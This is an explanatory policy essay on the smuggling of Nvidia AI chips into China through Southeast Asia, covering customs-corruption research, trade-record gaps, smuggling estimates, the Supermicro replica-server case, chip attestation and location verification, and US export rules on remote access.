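In late 2025 the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte delivered a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Reporters had found the rack's serial numbers in Chinese financing documents. Three days later Gigabyte confirmed that the numbers matched its Malaysian shipment and said it did not know how the equipment had reached China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

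The Rakyat Post reports that the rack was a sample unit. Gigabyte says it had every export permit it needed and a signed promise that the rack would not be diverted. Gigabyte later sent the same customer more shipments, which were smaller. It has not named the customer, and the evidence does not establish that Megaspeed diverted the rack.

According to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*, Jensen Huang had earlier argued that these racks would be difficult to smuggle because of their size and weight. A loaded rack weighs well over a tonne, which should make it hard to hide, but only if an officer inspects the shipment.

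This case is a good test of Malaysian law because the rack reached Malaysia months after the permit requirement began, unlike the Speedmatrix shipments that The New York Times traced. Whoever re-exported it either had a permit or broke the rule, and the ministry can check whether anyone applied.

The discovery came from financing records, not from customs in either country. Lenders want the serial numbers of equipment used as collateral. Reuters found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had borrowed against, much of it at the same site. Such records are weaker evidence than a photograph of the rack, because a dishonest borrower can list machines it doesn't have, but this borrower had the serial numbers of a real rack.

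Gigabyte said that, as of 30 November, neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. Either could have asked the company for the customer's name without Malaysia's permission.

### Research on corrupt customs services

Customs agencies can assign inspectors at random so that importers can't arrange to get an inspector they have bribed. Madagascar's main port had this rule. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes, Raballand and colleagues, 2023) tested whether officials followed it and found that some brokers and inspectors were paired far more often than chance would produce. These pairs' declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. The researchers estimate that the scheme cost about 3 percent of all taxes collected at the port, with most of the losses involving a handful of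 inspectors and brokers.

The authorities then had an outside party assign inspectors. This disrupted the old scheme, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but officials and brokers found a new way to manipulate the process and corruption rose again.

Customs services could run the same test on exports of computer equipment, using records they already have. Suppose that an airport has ten inspectors and a broker files 200 declarations a year. Each inspector should get about 20. Chance will often produce 25 but almost never 60. A chip smuggler may make only a few shipments, which makes the test harder. If a broker files three declarations, the chance that they all go to the same inspector is

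$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^3 = 0.01$$

This pattern looks suspicious for one broker, but among a thousand such brokers, about ten would show it by chance. Customs can therefore use it to decide whose boxes to open, but not to prove a bribe.

Another option is pre-shipment inspection, in which a government hires a private company to check goods in the country they are leaving and report what they are. Dean Yang's *Integrity for Hire* (2008) found that, after countries adopted such programmes, annual growth in import-duty revenue rose by 15 to 30 percentage points, while other taxes showed no similar change. The countries chose when to adopt the programmes, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it suggests hired inspectors can make up for an unreliable customs service.

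Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008) is less encouraging. The Philippines had required pre-shipment inspection only for consignments worth at least $5,000, and importers had been avoiding duty by declaring lower values. The government lowered the threshold to $500 for goods from certain countries, which allowed Yang to compare them with goods from elsewhere. Importers used this method less, but they sent more goods through export processing zones, where no duty was payable, and Yang could not reject the possibility that total evasion had stayed the same. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large volumes, presumably because finding a new route costs money and is worthwhile only if the savings are large enough.

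AI chips are among the most valuable cargo, so smugglers can afford to switch to a seaport or another country if Kuala Lumpur's airport becomes difficult to use. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but not to India, one of the three routes that C4ADS documented. A host state should therefore tighten controls at its free zones, ports and airports together, and the exporting state should watch for sudden growth in orders from neighbouring countries.

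Seizures alone are unlikely to make smuggling unprofitable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler sells at $m$ times the purchase price and has no other costs, it breaks even when customs seizes a share

$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

of its chips. That is a third at a markup of 1.5 and half at a markup of 2. Transport and bribes lower the threshold somewhat, but no customs service opens anything like a third of its cargo.

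Inspections are more useful for identifying smugglers than for intercepting chips. Suppose customs opens 5 percent of consignments at random and a syndicate sends 20 a year. On average, the syndicate loses only 5 percent of its servers, but the chance that customs finds at least one consignment in a year is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. Customs can then trace the serial numbers to the supplier, who can name the first buyer and stop selling to it. If the official who runs the selection works for the syndicate, however, the chance that its consignments are inspected falls to zero, even though the airport can still report that it opens 5 percent of its cargo.

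### Comparing two countries' records

A bribed officer can change what one country records, but usually not what its trading partner records. Analysts can therefore compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports to look for false records. The best-known study of this kind, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was about 3 percent larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax. It also tended to be smaller for products when similar products had high taxes, which suggests that importers were passing off heavily taxed goods as lightly taxed ones.

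Freight charges and clerical errors affect all products, but there is no obvious innocent reason for the gaps to grow with the tax rate, so Fisman and Wei did not need to explain every gap.

When chips are re-exported, the exporter is usually the one with a reason to lie. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes, so the recipient can often declare them honestly with little risk. The host state's records will then show fewer servers leaving than actually left.

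Suppose, using invented figures, that a host state records sending $30 million of servers to Hong Kong in a year, while Hong Kong records receiving $330 million from the host state. If the whole $300 million gap were smuggling, it would represent 7,500 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. But part of the gap may have innocent causes.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Gap between the two records | 300 |
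| Freight and insurance, which only Hong Kong includes in the value | −10 |
| Servers that left in December and arrived in January, at the start of the year | −20 |
| Servers that the host state records as parts | −50 |
| Goods that cross a free zone, which the host state does not count as exports | −120 |
| Unexplained | 100 |

The unexplained $100 million would be 2,500 chips, or fewer if some of the servers contain no controlled chips. The $120 million deducted for free-zone goods could include some of the shipments the analyst is looking for, because Malaysia's permit also covers goods in transit and customs made both of its large 2026 seizures in a free zone. Statisticians have a good reason to leave out goods in transit, but adding the full deduction back gives 5,500 chips.

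Billing can also create a false gap between a country's recorded chip sales and its imports. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where it bills the customer, which may not be where the chips go. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's large share of that revenue comes from customers that use the country as a billing location. According to HeadTopics, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter it. Subtracting Singapore's imports from Nvidia's Singapore revenue will therefore make billions of dollars of chips appear to be missing when they went straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre somewhere else. Customs statistics can contain a similar mistake if a clerk enters the country on the invoice instead of the country the goods left.

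China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch calls the pattern "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The cautious wording is sensible because transit trade could explain a good part of the gap, and neither country's total separates controlled chips from ordinary servers.

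Fisman and Wei's approach suggests a better test, which is to check whether the gap for servers widened after Washington tightened its controls in late 2023 while the gaps for printers and laptops on the same routes did not. Matching records wouldn't rule out re-exports, however. Before July 2025, a Malaysian company could send restricted servers to China and declare them truthfully, which would leave no gap.

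### Estimates of how many chips reach China

Seizures don't show how many chips are smuggled, because nobody knows what share customs catches. If the 102 servers seized in June and October held eight chips each, customs seized 816 chips. The total smuggled would be about 82,000 if customs caught 1 percent of them, and about 4,000 if it caught 20 percent. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. A rise in seizures could come from more smuggling or more thorough searches, and a fall to zero could mean that the smugglers left or that they bribed a supervisor.

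CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its model repeatedly simulates two kinds of smuggler, drawing uncertain numbers such as order sizes from plausible ranges. One kind uses shell companies to buy fairly small lots from resellers. The other sets up a real cloud company abroad, buys in bulk from server builders and re-exports part of the stock. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warns that sellers' claims are unreliable.

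In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate was the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

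Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first counted chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure for allegations that might be false or overstated and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second counted chips on sale in China by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer and got a median of about 700,000. The published range combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

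The estimate from known cases depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is about 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because no such figure exists for chips. At that rate, a total of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies that about 130,000 were detected. The same number detected would imply a total of 1.3 million if the share were 10 percent, and about 165,000 if it were 80 percent.

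Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000. One is the Supermicro prosecution, where the indictment says most of the servers went to China. The other is the hardware Bloomberg could not account for at Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had found that hardware in other warehouses, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips were diverted.

Other estimates are similar, but they share much of the same evidence. Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

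The trade gap comes from customs records, so it is a more independent check. If the whole $3.2 billion difference between the Chinese and Malaysian figures were AI servers, at the manufacturers' prices in Epoch's list of cases, it would equal roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade through this one country would then account for between a fifth and a little over a quarter of Epoch's median. This makes an estimate in the hundreds of thousands more plausible, unless transit trade and ordinary servers account for most of the gap.

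## Checking that installed chips are still there

The prosecution of three men connected to the server builder Supermicro is one of the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips. It also shows in unusual detail what can happen when inspectors check on chips that are already gone.

### The replica servers

Prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and a general manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly directed executives at a South-east Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went through Taiwan to the company, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they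 went on to China.

The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The servers Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each on average. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,250 servers.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed how fast the orders were growing, held shipments and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* summarises the indictment's account of what followed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas, some of which it allegedly reused for a Commerce Department inspection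 in December. Surveillance cameras recorded a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and another man preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it worked.

They have not publicly named the buyer. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2026 that it was OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and that Alibaba was among the final customers. AsiaOne reported that Alibaba denied any business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and said its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. Reuters could not reach OBON. The Justice Department did not accuse any public official in its announcement. But if Bloomberg is right, a Thai official who helped inspect that warehouse would have been checking a company tied to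 his own government's programme.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. The company announced in August that an independent review had cleared its current senior managers of knowing about the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

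An inspector who only compares a sticker with a list hasn't checked that the chip is there. The problem was worse in the warehouse because nobody expects a boxed server to be running, so the lack of heat, noise and an electricity bill raised no questions. BIS could treat any chip that isn't switched on as unverified and give the buyer a deadline for installing it.

### What an inspector does on site

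Avellar and Grunewald describe a better visit. The company first uploads its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its receiving logs and the names of the people who will meet the inspectors. When the inspectors arrive, they check those people's credentials against the names submitted, which might have exposed the defendant who allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. They then check a random sample of serial numbers, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. They take photographs stamped with the time and place and file a report.

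Asking for these documents also warns the company that a visit is coming. Requiring the company to file them monthly would avoid this, because the inspectors would already have them.

The inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record everything ever shipped to a buyer rather than what is there today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Even a rough estimate can help, though. If inspectors expect thousands of chips and the building only has room for a few hundred, they have reason to suspect that some are missing before they check any serial numbers.

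Aarne and Grunewald estimated that each visit in their audit scheme would cost roughly $3,000, which is cheap for the trade. But visits are also the method most exposed to a compromised official, who can leak the date, refuse entry or take a bribe, so the Gujarat lessons about paying and assigning inspectors apply.

### Fifty-nine checks, and how to ruin them

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a share $p$ of the chips is missing and an inspector checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

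$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 5 percent missing, 59 checks are enough for 95 percent confidence:

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 59 checks work about as well in a hall of 100,000 chips as in one of 5,000. Smaller losses take more checks to detect. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, the inspector needs 299. Chips tend to be removed a whole server or rack at a time, so checking 59 chips in a single rack is closer to making one check than 59. The inspector must therefore draw the sample from the whole site.

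The formula assumes that nobody knows the sample in advance, that the inspector can tell a chip from a replica, and that he reports what he finds. The table shows how the 95 percent changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| What goes wrong, with 5 percent of chips missing and 59 checks | Chance that a missing chip is found and reported |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 percent |
| The site learns 49 of the 59 serial numbers beforehand and covers those gaps | 40 percent |
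| Replicas fill every gap and fool the inspector nine times in ten | 26 percent |
| There is a four-in-five chance that the inspector has taken a bribe | 19 percent |
| The site learns the whole list and covers those gaps | 0 |

Leaking the list of chips to be checked is so damaging because it makes cheating easy. If 500 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 59 will include about three of the missing ones on average. An owner who has the list only has to explain away those three chips instead of all 500.

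Checking more chips also does little if the inspector has been bribed. Even if he examined all 10,000, the figure in the table would rise only from 19 to 20 percent.

A leak of the inspection list is the easiest failure to prevent. A computer in Washington can randomly select the serial numbers to check once the inspector is in the data hall, so there is no list to sell beforehand. To detect replicas, inspectors need to test the chip itself.

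### Inspecting by video

Inspectors who work remotely can't be bribed in person at the site. Remote inspection can use fixed cameras that film the racks continuously, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor abroad tells them where to turn, which server to open and which code to hold up.

Arms inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material, puts them in housings that show if someone has tampered with them. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

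Generated video is a new problem, since a live feed could now show a hall full of servers that doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that carry a cryptographic certificate, so the auditor knows which device made the pictures, and placing each camera within view of another. Unscripted requests during a walkthrough also make a fake harder to prepare. The commercial camera they consider suitable has the certificates, but they could not confirm that it records its location or the time.

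They rate video as cheaper than a visit but less effective, and give no cost estimate. Video moves the risk of bribery from the inspector to the staff who install and carry the cameras. A local official has less influence over an auditor in another country, but can still tell the operator that a secrecy law forbids filming.

Even perfect pictures of a data centre in Bangkok would give inspectors no information about servers that never arrived there. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its early safeguards concentrated on inspecting facilities and it failed to detect a secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

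### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine and return it. If the chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate.

Technicians routinely pull chips out of servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. They conclude that random returns would add only a small fraction to this work, but that depends on whether BIS draws the sample from one site or a whole country. A site with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, so returning 59 would more than double the number. In a country with 500,000 chips, 59 returns would add less than 3 percent, but they would test the country as a whole rather than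 any one building. Chips in newer hardware may also be harder to return, since a technician working on one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks normally pulls out a liquid-cooled tray holding four chips.

The deadline is meant to show that the chip was in the country when the request arrived. This evidence is rough, because two days is long enough to fly a chip from much of Asia. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established courier, whose records show where it collected the parcel.

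No inspector has to enter a building, so no host-state official can refuse entry. BIS would instead have to trust the embassy's staff, who would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. The scheme would also need a central registry of chips and their owners, which does not exist. And if a friendly ministry can excuse a late chip, the scheme will fail as the Rajasthan nurses' time clocks did.

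### Making the chip prove its identity

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique, secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to move to other hardware than a sticker is. In a process called attestation, a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against a record from the manufacturer. The number is new each time, so an old answer won't work.

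None of the replicas in the Supermicro case could have produced an attestation signature. If a Commerce officer had chosen a few dozen machines, had them plugged in and requested a signature from each, he would have learned within hours that they were empty. An officer doing this check should bring his own laptop and cable to be sure that the signatures come from the machines in the room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first, because it is quick, and then using attestation to confirm them.

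Each check costs almost nothing once the software exists, and a bribed inspector can't produce a signature from a chip that is in Shanghai. An inspector can still skip the check, so the result should go directly to BIS rather than into the inspector's notes. But attestation doesn't show where a chip is, and it doesn't work on a chip that is packed in a box.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting a chip's private key the main security issue, since anyone who extracted the key could answer checks in the chip's place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the hardware needn't be impossible to break into as long as a break-in leaves traces, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. That standard seems right for most smugglers. A national intelligence service might be able to extract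 a key, but a reseller in Johor probably couldn't, and he would have to do it for thousands of chips.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

The same signed reply can also limit where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the answer. If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal moves at speed $v$, the chip is no farther away than

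$$d = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in ordinary optical fibre, so a reply in 4 milliseconds puts the chip within about 400 km. In a vacuum, light travels about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to about 600 km. The larger figure is safer to use because radio links carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed. Ordinary delays only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply may just be due to a busy network.

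Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. Hong Kong is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and 25 by fibre. A 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hong Kong. But the same reply to a landmark in Hanoi wouldn't show that the chip was in Vietnam, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km away. Vietnam would need a shorter time limit or more landmarks.

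Using several landmarks narrows the possible area. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles adds only a third of a millisecond to a round trip by fibre, so small delays in the equipment can affect the estimate. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre in Johor from its neighbour, or reliably from one across the strait in Singapore, which matters if a licence names a particular building.

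AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is unreliable for checking where chips are, because its signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls.

Someone with enough control over the network, or over a landmark, can also manipulate reply times to make a chip seem to be where it isn't. To counter this, Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry of where each chip should be and a dense set of landmarks near the riskiest countries. In a state with a strong informal network, it would also matter who owns the building housing the landmark. BIS could put some landmarks in neighbouring countries and compare the results.

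Location verification is cheap by any estimate. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the proposal that much of this discussion builds on, estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite higher figures from the same research of up to $1 million for the chips' software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the top figure is about the value of the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October.

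Besides being cheap, timing can cover every installed chip every day, so there is no list of sampled chips to leak. But a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in a box, on a network cut off from the internet, or in China. Even a site that follows the rules will have some unresponsive chips on any given day, but they should be different chips from month to month, as technicians finish repairs and start new ones. The chips to ask about are those that never respond. The Gigabyte rack that turned up in Shanghai would have failed to respond, or shown up as too far away, long before reporters traced it.

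### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 for customers to monitor their chips and released generally in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service assesses location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but supports attestation only on the last two. Of the chips in the Supermicro indictment, it therefore supports attestation on the B200 but not on the H100 or H200.

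On 30 November 2026, between Jensen Huang's reinstatement and his Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips; for comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more than 136,000.

Nvidia has not given a start date or a list of covered models. It also has not said what happens to a customer who refuses, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. As announced, the requirement does not cover a foreign buyer that wants servers for its own use. Nvidia says it will also keep making physical checks at customers' sites.

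Companies may accept this requirement more readily than one might expect. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worried about another hurdle for customers who had already passed their checks, but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped them get approval. Honest buyers can easily use the tool to show that their chips are still where they were installed, while smugglers can't.

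A larger worry is that Nvidia, which miscounted Megaspeed's chips, will hold the results. It has not said whether BIS will see any data outside an audit. BIS could receive the signed replies directly and check them itself.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill unanimously in March 2026.

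Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a proposed measure would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to put the measure in the annual defence bill. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

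The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic on-site audits, certification by American companies that keep continuous control of their chips, timing by landmark servers, or other methods that the Commerce Secretary might accept. The "or" may matter a good deal, because an importer with a friendly auditor would choose the audit. A later text, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, called for an assessment of possible methods, their costs and their feasibility. If the final law leaves the choice to Commerce, the department could let low-risk buyers choose their method and require timing wherever inspectors are easy to bribe.

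The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection mattered legally because the version of the bill that Avellar and Grunewald quote requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law passes. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

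Trade groups have also argued that the technology must first be validated on a global scale. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it, and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. Nvidia's own announcement has since made it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible. A better objection is that it is untested, because a tool that runs on 100,000 chips belonging to willing customers has not been tried against many owners who want to cheat. Commerce could address this by starting in a few high-risk countries and paying a team to try to defeat the system.

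Nvidia also disputes the need for tracking. It told MIT Technology Review in October that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The cases Epoch AI collected would amount to about a seventh of the AI computing power in China if every allegation were true. Some allegations may be false, but even half that amount would be hard to call insignificant.

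Some critics also object on privacy grounds, comparing the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for a government back door in encrypted telephones. The comparison is weak if the check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it computes. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good, particularly as Washington was negotiating chip deals country by country. A foreign government might well prefer another supplier to a chip that reports its location to the United States. But the bill doesn't require a single technology, and a data centre with no internet connection could rely on audits.

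The bill would help find chips but not switch them off. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected. That would give Washington far more power over other countries' data centres and make the Clipper comparison fairer.

### Methods that work without the host state

Reply timing and attestation need the least from a host government, because the chip responds to a landmark over the internet and no official has to grant access, approve paperwork or share records. Random returns need almost as little, since they involve only the owner and a courier. Video requires the host government to tolerate cameras that send pictures abroad. On-site inspection requires permission, or at least an official who doesn't object.

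All of these methods still need the chip's owner to cooperate, which the exporting state can make a condition of sale. A host government could order its data centres to refuse, or a state telephone company could block the traffic. Either would be a public, dated act, and harder to disguise than never issuing an inspector's visa. Scher and Thiergart note that on-chip methods can be designed to reveal only a chip's general location, which might make them easier for a government to accept than foreign inspectors in its data centres.

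BIS could check every installed chip daily by timing its response. If a chip stops responding, BIS could ask the site to show it on video or return it, and send its few officers only to sites that can't account for their chips. If the host state refuses them entry, BIS can stop further sales to the site, which requires only Washington's approval.

These checks would not have caught Speedmatrix if, as is also suspected, its chips stayed in Malaysia and were used to serve Chinese customers. The serial numbers would all have matched and the replies all arrived on time.

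## Controlling remote use of chips and access to models

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without taking delivery of it. It can rent the chip in Johor, send its data there over a cable, train a model and download the result without anything passing through customs.

Chinese companies began renting remote access to restricted chips soon after the first controls. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report on iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could still rent access to them through third parties.

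Renting chips looked lawful because BIS regulated goods and a rental was a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), since the provider ships nothing to the user. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes this position as nearly twenty years old. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), chip demand fell in China and rose in its neighbours, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Smuggling probably explains part of this shift, but an operator who could legally serve Chinese customers from Johor had little need to smuggle chips.

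### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China and Russia.

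The section covers data centres in any foreign country, including those run by American cloud companies. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could rent as much computing power as it liked in Virginia under this section. American investigators can at least subpoena an operator in Virginia, but a Malaysian minister might still ask why the same company is considered a security threat when it rents chips in Johor.

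The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a change to a restricted use after delivery as an in-country transfer. An operator that bought chips to serve local banks therefore needs a licence if it then signs a large Chinese tenant, even if no server moves and the operator had no part in the original import.

Calling a rental a transfer ties it to goods, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate, but its power to regulate the service itself is less clear. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote use. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack the statutory authority for parts of the rule. A well-funded operator that loses its chip supply could argue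 the same in an American court.

The licence requirement also covers indirect access. A data centre's supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre's customer, even an otherwise acceptable one in Singapore, is training or helping to train models for a Chinese company, or providing models to one.

BIS reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial as it does when a Chinese company wants to own the servers.

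The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social network. These systems may only rank, filter or suggest content or products, and may not generate anything new. To use the exemption, a supplier must report the Chinese company's name, the TPP provided and the checks performed, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But a chip used to rank videos can train a language model at other times, and an inspector looking at the rack could not tell which it was doing.

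The rule's preamble also seems to contradict the exemption. Katten note that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days, after which they need a licence. BIS now has to explain a text that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

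### The deadline for existing operators

Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025. At that pace, an operator has about four weeks to identify its customers and write the application.

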